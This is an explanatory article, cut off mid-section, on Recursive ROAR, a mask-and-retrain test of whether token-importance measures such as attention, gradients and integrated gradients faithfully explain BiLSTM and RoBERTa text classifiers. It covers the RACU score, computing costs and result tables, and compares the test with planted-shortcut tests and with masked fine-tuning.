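# Recursive ROAR: testing whether importance measures for text classifiers are faithful

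## What is a faithful importance measure, and why retrain a model to test one?

Recursive ROAR tests importance measures, which explain a text classifier's prediction by scoring how much each word of the input mattered to it. A researcher masks the words with the highest scores, retrains the classifier on the masked text, computes the scores again and repeats. If the scores pick out words that the classifier uses, its performance should fall further than it does with random masking. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) introduced the test in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (NLP is natural language processing). They adapted it from ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, which Google Brain researchers had designed for image classifiers.

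A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The review "The movie is great . I really liked it ." has ten tokens, counting both full stops, and a sentiment classifier should label it positive. An importance measure gives each token a number. A high number for "great" is a claim that the word contributed a lot to the positive label. That claim could be false for this particular classifier, even though it sounds right to anyone who reads English.

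In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany correct answers, but the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with the model's decision.

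Usually nobody has a correct explanation to compare an importance measure with. People can mark the words they would rely on themselves, but this only measures plausibility, and anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers can build artificial tasks in which they know which tokens matter, though a model may behave differently on ordinary text. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They call for degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between models and tasks. They also point out, without endorsing the assumption, that all scores of this kind assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is hard to maintain for a phrase like "not bad".

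### Four importance measures

Madsen and colleagues tested four measures. In the formulas below, $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, written as a table with one row per token and one column per word in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column for that token's word and zeros elsewhere. $f(\mathbf{x})_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$.

Attention weights come from inside the model. The classifier here is a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text once forwards and once backwards and produces a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$, the hidden state, for each token. An attention layer then gives each token a number $s_i$ and rescales these numbers into weights $\alpha_i$:

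$$s_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\tanh(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where the model learns $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ in training. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{h}_i$. So $\alpha_i$ is the weight of token $i$'s hidden state in that sum. It costs nothing extra to compute. The catch is that each hidden state also carries information from the surrounding words, so a large weight at the position of "great" need not mean that the word "great" did the work.

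The gradient measure uses the slope of the class score with respect to the input:

$$g_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f(\mathbf{x})_c \right\rVert_2 .$$

Each token has one slope for every word in the vocabulary, and the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squares) combines these slopes into one number. A large value means the score is sensitive to small changes at that position. The norm discards the direction of the change, so it doesn't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

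Input times gradient multiplies each entry of the table by its slope:

$$\mathbf{x} \odot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f(\mathbf{x})_c .$$

Because each row holds a single 1, only the slope for the word present remains. The result keeps its sign and can be read as a linear estimate of how much the score would drop if that word were removed.

Both gradient formulas look at the model only at the input itself, where the score may have gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but at $x = 2$ the slope is zero, and a gradient measure gives $x$ no credit at all. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ to the input:

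$$\mathrm{IG}(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}') \odot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla f\!\left(\mathbf{x}' + \tfrac{j}{k}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\right)_{c} .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a credit of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, apart from the error of using a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of this difference. Madsen and colleagues used a baseline of all zeros and $k = 50$ steps, so the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

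Integrated gradients is often considered better founded than its rivals because Sundararajan and colleagues derived it from axioms. One axiom requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. Another requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature receives a non-zero score. A recent taxonomy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), notes that several sets of axioms lead to the same formula, but that each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. The axioms also don't show whether removing the top-ranked tokens would reduce a given classifier's performance most, which only an experiment can settle.

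### Two shortcuts that failed for attention

Attention was the first of these measures to cause a public argument in NLP. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in BiLSTMs agreed only weakly with gradients. On IMDB film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Shuffling the weights, or replacing them with very different ones found by search, often barely changed the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights stressed "waste" and the substitutes stressed "was", but the output was the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substitution, because the model learns to compute its attention weights along with everything else and might never produce the substitutes. They trained complete models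 to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words, and partly succeeded, though with less extreme weights. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention predicts importance, but noisily. These results don't settle whether attention is faithful. When attention and gradients disagree, the gradients may be the unfaithful ones, a limitation that Jain and Wallace acknowledged. Altering the weights by hand puts the model in a state it may never reach otherwise, and a model trained to attend to different words is not the model under study.

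### Erasing what is supposedly important

A more direct approach is to take the important parts of the input away. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, did this with images. They ranked small square regions by importance, overwrote them with random pixels one after another, starting with the most important, and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. Their summary number is the average fall over $L$ steps,

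$$\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(\mathbf{x}^{(0)}) - f(\mathbf{x}^{(k)}) \right\rangle ,$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ regions have gone and the brackets denote an average over images. For comparison they erased regions in random order.

According to the erasure principle, removing important information should hurt the model's performance more than removing information at random. Testing a measure this way requires neither a known correct explanation nor human opinions about which words should matter. For text, Madsen and colleagues replace tokens with the placeholder [MASK] instead of deleting them, so that the model cannot use a change in the text's length as a clue.

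Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that the score may drop on damaged images simply because the network never saw such images in training. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, and a model's errors on them may have nothing to do with the missing information. This problem may have appeared in the original experiments. On one of the three image collections, gradient-based rankings did worse than random order, which Samek and colleagues attributed to the pictures being unlike those in the classifier's training set.

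Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a text example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose we train a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then test an explanation by masking the word. The model now receives only a [MASK] token, which is the same for every word and was absent from its training data. Its output depends largely on its starting weights and on settings its designer chose, and so does the test score. Hase and colleagues found that adding randomly masked copies of texts to the training data raised accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 percentage points.

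### ROAR: remove, then retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the strangeness by training new models on the damaged inputs. ROAR runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute the importance of every pixel in every training and test image, and rank the pixels within each image.
3. Replace the top 10% with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced, always using the original ranking.
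4. For each version, train a new classifier from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times, because training runs vary.
5. Do the same with pixels chosen at random, and compare.

If accuracy falls below this random baseline, the measure identifies pixels that carry information the classifier can use. Accuracy at or above the baseline means the ranking did no better than chance at removing such information.

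The main argument for retraining comes from one comparison. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, had 76.68% accuracy on clean images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Removing 90% of the pixels at random reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. The images therefore still contained most of the information the network needed, and accuracy fell so far without retraining mostly because they looked unlike the images the network was trained on.

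An experiment on a small artificial dataset supported the same conclusion. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and Hooker and colleagues removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

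Some widely used methods did poorly when tested with ROAR. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means a better importance measure.

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector that ignores the model | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
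| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.41% |

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network) all did worse than chance here. The pattern was much the same on two other datasets, of birds and of food, and at other shares of removed pixels, except that guided backpropagation had a slight advantage when only 10% were removed. The two successful methods both compute importance on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the results, and VarGrad takes their variance. Neither noise nor squaring alone explains their success. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy results without squaring, also failed to beat chance, and squaring without noise lifted the basic methods only slightly above it. Hooker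 and colleagues did not settle why the two methods succeeded, but noticed that they tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

The drawback of retraining is that the network being tested is no longer the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that if accuracy drops below the random baseline, the removed pixels were still very likely informative to the original model. Hase and colleagues are less convinced. They argue that for a particular trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused any drop in confidence, and that asking what would have happened had the masked input been familiar means asking about another model. They still want masked inputs to be familiar, so that chance features of training do not affect the score, but they would train a single model on both complete and masked inputs and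 explain that one. ROAR also evaluates a measure only over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the explanation of a single review is faithful.

A clear fall in performance below the random baseline counts in favour of a measure, but a flat curve is inconclusive because the inputs may be redundant. For example, with "great" masked, a retrained classifier can still predict the sentiment of the example review from "liked".

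## How does Recursive ROAR work, and how is its score computed?

ROAR ranks the tokens of the example review only once, so "liked" can remain in the text. Suppose the classifier relies on "great" alone. A faithful importance measure then gives "liked" a low score. In the illustration by Madsen and colleagues, ROAR masks "great" and then "movie", the second word in the original ranking, which leaves "The [MASK] is [MASK] . I really liked it ." The retrained classifier can use "liked" instead, so performance hardly falls. The curve looks the same as if the measure had ranked irrelevant words highest, even though the measure was right about the first classifier.

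Recursive ROAR recomputes the ranking after each retraining. Once "great" is masked, the new classifier has to get the sentiment from "liked". A faithful measure then ranks "liked" first, so the next round masks it too, leaving "The movie is [MASK] . I really [MASK] it ." Madsen and colleagues therefore count a flat curve in Recursive ROAR as evidence against the measure.

### The procedure

1. Train a classifier on the complete texts and measure its performance on the test set.
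2. For every text in the dataset, including the training texts, compute how much each token mattered to the score for the gold label (the correct class recorded in the dataset).
3. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in each text.
4. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
5. Compute the importance measure again with the new classifier on the masked texts, and mask another 10% of each text's original tokens. Earlier masks stay in place.
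6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the masking ratio reaches 100%.
7. For the random baseline, mask the same shares of tokens at random and retrain at each ratio.

The difference between Recursive ROAR and ROAR is which model supplies the importance scores. The instructions for the official code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Measuring if attention is explanation with ROAR*, describe this difference as one setting. To choose which tokens to mask at a ratio of 30%, Recursive ROAR uses the model trained at 20%, while ROAR always uses the model trained on complete texts.

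Explaining the gold label instead of the model's own prediction matters when the model is wrong. If a measure correctly identified the misleading tokens behind a wrong prediction, masking them could improve performance, and the measure would look unfaithful. This would happen more often with a classifier that makes many mistakes. The drawback of using the gold label is that the choice of masked tokens can reveal it.

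Madsen and colleagues ran the test on the BiLSTM and on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, pretrained on a large body of general text. That pretraining included the [MASK] token, so each round requires only fine-tuning (further training on the task at hand).

Some tokens are never ranked, such as the markers for the start and end of the text in RoBERTa's input. Several tasks also have a second text, which is never masked. In SNLI, for example, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and only one of the two sentences is masked. At a masking ratio of 100%, the BiLSTM still scores 67% on SNLI, against a baseline of 34% for always guessing the most common class, because the intact sentence is a good predictor by itself. On the other seven datasets, both models score within three percentage points of the baseline for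 each dataset at this ratio, so the length of the text, which masking preserves, helps them very little.

Madsen and colleagues repeat everything from five random starting points (seeds) and plot the average performance with a 95% confidence interval. They count a fall below the random baseline only if it is statistically significant. Performance means accuracy on some datasets and F1 on others. F1 takes into account both the cases a classifier misses and its false alarms, and for most of the F1 datasets it is averaged over the classes. So on IMDB, which has two classes of about equal size, always guessing one class scores roughly 33% rather than 50%.

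### A check with a known answer

To check the recursion, Madsen and colleagues returned to the artificial dataset from the original ROAR experiments, where the correct order of removal is known. Each example has a label and 16 features $\mathbf{x}$, which follow the formula

$$\mathbf{x} = \tfrac{1}{10}\left(z\,\mathbf{a} + \epsilon\right) + \eta\,\mathbf{d} .$$

The label is 1 if the number $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, while $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise. All three are sampled again for each example, while the vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ stay fixed. The four informative features are those with a non-zero entry in $\mathbf{a}$. They are redundant because they all carry the same $z$. The other twelve can still help a linear model somewhat, because it can subtract one feature from another to cancel the shared noise $\eta$. A single ranking can therefore place one of these twelve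 above a feature that carries $z$.

The correct order removes the four informative features first, in any sequence. Madsen and colleagues used the weights of a logistic regression as the importance measure, because these weights directly determine how the model's output depends on each feature. Recursive ROAR's accuracy curve was identical to the curve for the correct order. ROAR's curve lay between the curves for the correct and worst orders.

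This linear example shows that recursion can handle simple redundancy when the explanation is sound, but it provides little evidence of how well the test works on text. The weights of a linear model are a good explanation from the start, and Madsen and colleagues did not try the recursion with a bad one. A neural text classifier can also use combinations of words, and on texts with hundreds of tokens, a 10% step masks dozens of them before the ranking is recomputed. Madsen (2024) presents the result as a demonstration that Recursive ROAR is an optimal metric in *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, but one linear example is not enough to support that conclusion.

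### From a curve to a single score

A full run gives performance at eleven masking ratios, from 0% to 100%. To compare measures across tasks and papers, Madsen and colleagues reduce the curve to one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $r_i$ be the masking ratio at step $i$, $p_i$ the performance when the measure chooses the tokens, and $b_i$ the random baseline. The last step is $I$, so $b_I$ is the baseline with everything masked. Then

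$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\left[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\right]}{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\left[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\right]} .$$

The score is the area between the random baseline and the importance measure's curve, divided by the area between the random baseline and a flat line at the fully masked performance. Both areas are calculated by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and adding up the strips between the lines.

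An invented example with only three masking ratios shows the arithmetic:

| Masking ratio | Random baseline | Measure | Baseline minus measure | Baseline minus its final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 70 | 55 | 15 | 20 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Each strip is 0.5 wide. The top of the fraction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(0+15) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(15+0) = 7.5,$$

and the bottom is

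$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(40+20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(20+0) = 20.$$

RACU is therefore $7.5/20$, or 37.5%.

The division accounts for how far performance can fall on each task. The BiLSTM drops from 90% to 33% on IMDB when all tokens are masked, but only from 78% to 67% on SNLI, where the second sentence is left unmasked. Without the division, even an excellent measure would get a small score on SNLI.

RACU is zero when the measure's curve matches the random baseline, or when the areas where it runs above and below the baseline cancel out. RACU is negative when the curve lies above the baseline overall, which means the classifier did better without the allegedly important tokens than without random ones. If the measure in the example had scored 75 at the middle point, the numerator would be −2.5 and RACU would be −12.5%.

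Even if performance falls to the fully masked level as soon as any masking begins, the score stays below 100%, because every curve starts from the same unmasked performance. In the example, a measure that lowers performance to 50 at the middle point scores only 10/20, or 50%. With ten steps and a baseline that falls in a straight line, the corresponding limit is 90%. The single score also omits the shape of the curve. Madsen gives the example of a measure that is faithful only for the top 20% of tokens, which is visible in the plot but not in RACU.

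### What recursion and step size change

Madsen and colleagues compared ROAR with Recursive ROAR on all eight datasets. The difference was clearest on Diabetes, where the classifier uses a patient's health records to decide whether the patient has diabetes. With the BiLSTM, the gradient and input times gradient measures passed as faithful only under Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the ranking. With RoBERTa, the same was true of these two measures and integrated gradients. Madsen attributes this to very long records that contain the same information in several places.

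Recursion removes redundancy completely only if each round masks a single token. If a round masks more, it may mask "great" and several unimportant words together, before the new ranking can bring "liked" to the top. But masking one token at a time would take about 500 rounds of retraining for a 500-token text, so the 10% step is a compromise. Madsen and colleagues also checked whether a few tokens held nearly all the importance, in which case a few single-token rounds would have been enough. In most cases, the top ten tokens did not hold enough of the importance.

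The researchers also ran the single-token version for ten rounds to see how using 10% steps instead affects the results. The table compares those ten rounds with the first 10% step, using RoBERTa for both. In bAbI-3, an artificial reading task, the classifier has to combine three sentences of a passage to answer a question.

| Task and measure | 10% masked in one round | 10 tokens masked one at a time |
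|---|---|---|
| bAbI-3, gradient | 65% (about 30 tokens) | 30% |
| Diabetes, integrated gradients | 65% (about 51 tokens) | 55% |

Masking ten tokens one at a time, and re-ranking the remaining tokens after each, lowered performance more than masking 30 or 51 tokens from a single ranking. Madsen therefore expects a complete run that masks one token at a time to give higher faithfulness scores.

The step size can change the score, even though the thesis says that the area between curves is invariant to it. That invariance applies only to the area calculation, where each strip counts in proportion to its width, so extra points on the same straight lines leave RACU unchanged. In the recursive procedure, smaller steps mask different tokens and produce a different curve. Two papers that use steps of 5% and 10% can therefore get different scores for the same measure on the same task. A flat curve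 is also weaker evidence against a measure when the steps are large, since some redundancy may remain.

Madsen writes that the single-token runs lead to the same conclusions, though less clearly. They do support the general conclusion that faithfulness depends on the task, but the order of the measures changed. In the full runs with the BiLSTM, integrated gradients had the highest average RACU of the four measures on IMDB (32.5%) and the lowest on all three bAbI tasks. After ten single-token rounds, Madsen describes it as the worst measure on IMDB and among the best on bAbI. The step size may not be the only cause, because ten tokens are a small part of a film review and a measure could rank the top few tokens poorly but later ones well. Still, someone using the test to choose a measure for a particular task might get a different winner with smaller steps.

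### Computing cost

Testing one measure on one dataset takes 20 trained models per seed. Nine are for the measure, at ratios from 10% to 90%, and nine are for the random baseline. The other two, at 0% and 100%, are shared because the choice of tokens makes no difference at those ratios. With five seeds, the total is 100 models, and each extra measure adds 45.

The run times that Madsen and colleagues report cover a single masking round with a single seed:

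| Dataset and model | Random | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 5 min | 5 min | 20 min |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 8 min | 10 min | 2 h 10 min |
| Diabetes, BiLSTM | 17 min | 23 min | 1 h 46 min |
| Diabetes, RoBERTa | 5 min | 7 min | 1 h 9 min |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 49 min | 48 min | 1 h 9 min |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 1 h 3 min | 1 h 28 min | 5 h 41 min |

One round across all datasets and measures took 13 hours 38 minutes for the BiLSTM and 17 hours 20 minutes for RoBERTa. At that rate, nine rounds with five seeds take about 25.5 days for the BiLSTM and 32.5 days for RoBERTa on one GPU. The two models' times are not comparable because the RoBERTa runs used a faster type of GPU.

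The test repeats the 50 steps of integrated gradients for every text in every round. On IMDB with RoBERTa, the gradient measure added about two minutes to a round compared with random masking, while integrated gradients added about two hours. Madsen says integrated gradients takes about two thirds of the total computing time. The reported times match this for RoBERTa (66%) but not for the BiLSTM (37%), where training takes up more of each round.

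Checking a single task takes much less computing time. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the gradient measure and the random baseline need about 13.5 hours over nine rounds and five seeds, not counting the ten shared models. The same test with integrated gradients takes more than four days. Madsen suggests leaving out integrated gradients when computing time is short, and using fewer seeds, since the results varied little between them. Madsen considers the test infeasible for methods such as SHAP, because each round needs an explanation of every text in the dataset and exact SHAP has to consider every possible combination of tokens.

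## Which importance measures proved faithful, and does the finding hold up?

Madsen and colleagues ran Recursive ROAR on the eight datasets below, all of which Jain and Wallace had used in their study of attention. The last two columns give each model's performance on complete texts.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Average tokens | BiLSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 20 | 82% | 94% |
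| IMDB | Whether a whole film review is positive or negative | 181 | 90% | 95% |
| SNLI | How two sentences relate | 16 | 78% | 91% |
| Diabetes | Whether a patient has diabetes, from health records | 2,207 | 81% | 76% |
| Anemia | Whether a patient's anaemia is chronic or acute, from health records | 2,267 | 88% | 86% |
| bAbI-1 | The answer to a question that requires one sentence of a passage | 38 | 100% | 100% |
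| bAbI-2 | The same, with two sentences | 96 | 68% | 100% |
| bAbI-3 | The same, with three sentences | 308 | 60% | 81% |

RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens, which excludes most of a typical health record. Differences between the two models on Diabetes and Anemia may therefore come from how much text each one processes.

The next table gives RACU scores for six of the datasets, in percent, where zero means no better than random masking.

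| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: input × gradient | BiLSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
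| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model. They make no general recommendation and advise practitioners to test the measures on their own task and model.

The clearest evidence that a measure's faithfulness depends on the model comes from SNLI, where integrated gradients is the worst of four measures with the BiLSTM and the best of three with RoBERTa. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±5 points for the BiLSTM score and ±1 point for the RoBERTa score, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the models differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so the experiment cannot show which of these is responsible.

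The evidence from bAbI-3 is weaker. Integrated gradients falls from 25.9% to −27.9% between the two models, but the second score has a wide interval, from −77.0% to −9.9%. RoBERTa was also unstable on this task, and the interval for its accuracy on complete passages runs from 61% to 88%. With only five seeds, one or two poor training runs could account for much of the spread.

On Anemia, the scores barely separate the measures. With RoBERTa, the interval for the gradient is 4.4% to 30.0%, and the interval for input times gradient is −14.0% to 31.5%. With the BiLSTM, both measures score about 1%, which is indistinguishable from random masking.

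Madsen and colleagues also write that no measure is consistently better than the others. It is true that none is consistently the best, but with RoBERTa, the plain gradient has a higher average score than input times gradient on all eight datasets, and on five of them the intervals do not overlap. The two take about the same amount of computation, so these results give a RoBERTa user no reason to choose input times gradient.

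### Attention, integrated gradients and the top 20% of tokens

Attention has the highest average score on five of the eight datasets and comes second on IMDB and bAbI-1. It does poorly only on SST, where it scores less than half as much as integrated gradients. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence against earlier work that judged attention unfaithful. The scores show that attention can pick out words the classifier uses, but its lead is clear only on SNLI. On Diabetes, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, its interval overlaps the plain gradient's.

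All of this applies to the BiLSTM, which has a single attention layer. RoBERTa has many sets of attention weights in several layers, and researchers have no agreed way to turn them into one score per token, so Madsen and colleagues left attention out of the RoBERTa experiments. Their results therefore provide little evidence about attention in the kind of model most people would now use for text classification.

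The paper concludes that integrated gradients is rarely worth the extra computation, but for RoBERTa this depends heavily on the task. Integrated gradients beats the plain gradient by 9.7 points on IMDB, 6.8 on SST and 6.0 on SNLI, and the two measures' intervals don't overlap on any of these datasets. However, it has the lowest average score on all three bAbI tasks and on Diabetes. It could therefore be a reasonable choice for explaining a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. The results count more against the belief that its axioms make it the safest choice everywhere than against using it at all.

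Madsen and colleagues also observed that performance usually drops most when the first 10% or 20% of tokens are masked, especially on the bAbI tasks. They infer that importance measures rank the top tokens well but become noisy further down. However, the curves could also reflect tasks that depend on a handful of words, where even a perfect ranking would produce a steep drop followed by a flat line because little performance would remain to lose.

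A practical argument for attention is that it is sparse, meaning it puts most of the total importance on a few tokens, which makes an explanation easier to read. The paper's main text describes attention as significantly sparser than the other measures, but the appendix reports that attention is the sparsest on some datasets, particularly bAbI, and integrated gradients is the sparsest in nearly all other cases. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the differences are too small to matter in practice.

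### A comparison with planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues at Google (2021) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. So that they would know which tokens mattered, they copied texts from real datasets, inserted invented tokens at random positions and set each copy's label according to a rule. In the simplest rule, one token decides the label. In another, that token counts only if a second one is also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens decides the label. These copies made each dataset 20% larger.

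They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sets containing only planted examples, every model scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. A faithful measure should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. The table gives precision, the share of the top one or two tokens that were planted, as a range across SST2 (a version of SST), IMDB and a collection of toxic comments. BERT is a pretrained model closely related to RoBERTa.

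| Measure | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ($L_2$ norm) | 37–100% | 50–56% | 99% | 87–100% |
| Input × gradient | 100% | 35–92% | 29–59% | 31–58% |

In tests with planted shortcuts, the plain gradient works very well for BERT but typically finds only one of two planted tokens for the LSTM, while input times gradient works much better for the LSTM than for BERT. Recursive ROAR shows the same pattern on the film-review datasets SST and IMDB, where input times gradient beats the plain gradient with the BiLSTM but loses to it with RoBERTa. This agreement is good evidence that a measure's faithfulness depends on the model, because the planted-shortcut tests involve neither masking nor repeated retraining. The pattern does not hold for every task, since the plain gradient does better with the BiLSTM on SNLI.

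Bastings and colleagues also found that small choices in computing a measure can change the result. For BERT on IMDB, integrated gradients found the single planted token 59% of the time with the all-zeros baseline that Madsen and colleagues used, and 99% of the time with a baseline of [MASK] tokens. On SST2, the same change raised precision from 29% to 71%. The Recursive ROAR scores for integrated gradients therefore apply only to the all-zeros version, and another baseline might have done better.

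Tests with planted shortcuts have their own limits. Bastings and colleagues report a single training run for each setting, so they give no confidence intervals. Madsen and colleagues consider this approach the most valid alternative to ROAR, but point out that a model may behave quite differently on texts with a planted clue than on ordinary ones. A measure could find an artificial token that determines the label and still fail on a review whose sentiment is spread over many words.

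### The same test without retraining

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, repeated much of the experiment without retraining. Their method, masked fine-tuning, prepares a single classifier for masked text in advance:

1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch complete.
2. For each of the remaining texts, draw a masking ratio between 0% and 100% at random, and mask that share of its tokens at random.
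3. After each pass through the training data, evaluate the classifier on a complete copy and a masked copy of the validation set, and keep the version that does best on both together.

The test then proceeds as in Recursive ROAR, except that the classifier stays the same throughout. The researcher needs explanations only for the test set, and the scores apply to the classifier that would actually be used.

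Measuring faithfulness by masking tokens works only if masked texts are in-distribution for the classifier. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar checked this in several ways on 16 datasets. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce average performance on complete texts, although some runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to learn bAbI-2 and bAbI-3. With every token masked, classifiers trained this way did about as well as always guessing the most common class, while ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers did worse.

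Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also used a statistical test called MaSF, which other researchers had developed for image classifiers. MaSF compares the model's internal values on a text with its values on randomly masked validation texts, and calculates how unusual the new values are. Only masked fine-tuning passed consistently when importance measures determined which tokens were masked. Even then, a few datasets, including bAbI-2, failed at 100% masking, which the researchers attribute to the small number of fully masked texts in the comparison set. Passing is also limited evidence, because this kind of test can detect strange inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar.

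The scores rose in almost every case, often by a lot. The table compares RACU, in percent, for RoBERTa-base, the same model size as before.

| Dataset | Gradient, Recursive ROAR | Gradient, masked fine-tuning | Integrated gradients, Recursive ROAR | Integrated gradients, masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 32.9 | 45.3 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 47.8 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 62.2 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
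| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 96.3 | 42.0 | 98.3 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 97.3 | −27.9 | 100.9 |

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar call this comparison imperfect. Recursive ROAR can distort its scores by leaking the gold label to the retrained classifier, and the two experiments explain different models. The SST2 training set is also about eight times as large as the SST set in the earlier study, and integrated gradients used 20 steps instead of 50. The rise could mean that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, or that the new test measures faithfulness more accurately. Scoring an ordinarily fine-tuned model without retraining would not distinguish between these possibilities, because masked texts would be out-of-distribution for that model.

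Scores are very high on bAbI-2 and on Diabetes, where the gradient reaches 91.8%. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar take this as a sign that only a few words are critical to these tasks. If so, the original curves may drop steeply and then flatten because the useful words are removed early, and the flat part is weak evidence of how well a measure ranks the remaining words.

### Why some scores exceed 100%

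The new experiment distinguishes absolute measures, which record only how much a token matters, from signed measures, which also record whether it supports the label or counts against it. In the sentence "The plot is dull but the acting is great", labelled positive, an absolute measure may rank both "dull" and "great" highly, while a signed measure ranks "great" first and "dull" last. Masking "great" leaves "dull" as the only sentiment word, so the classifier is likely to predict "negative".

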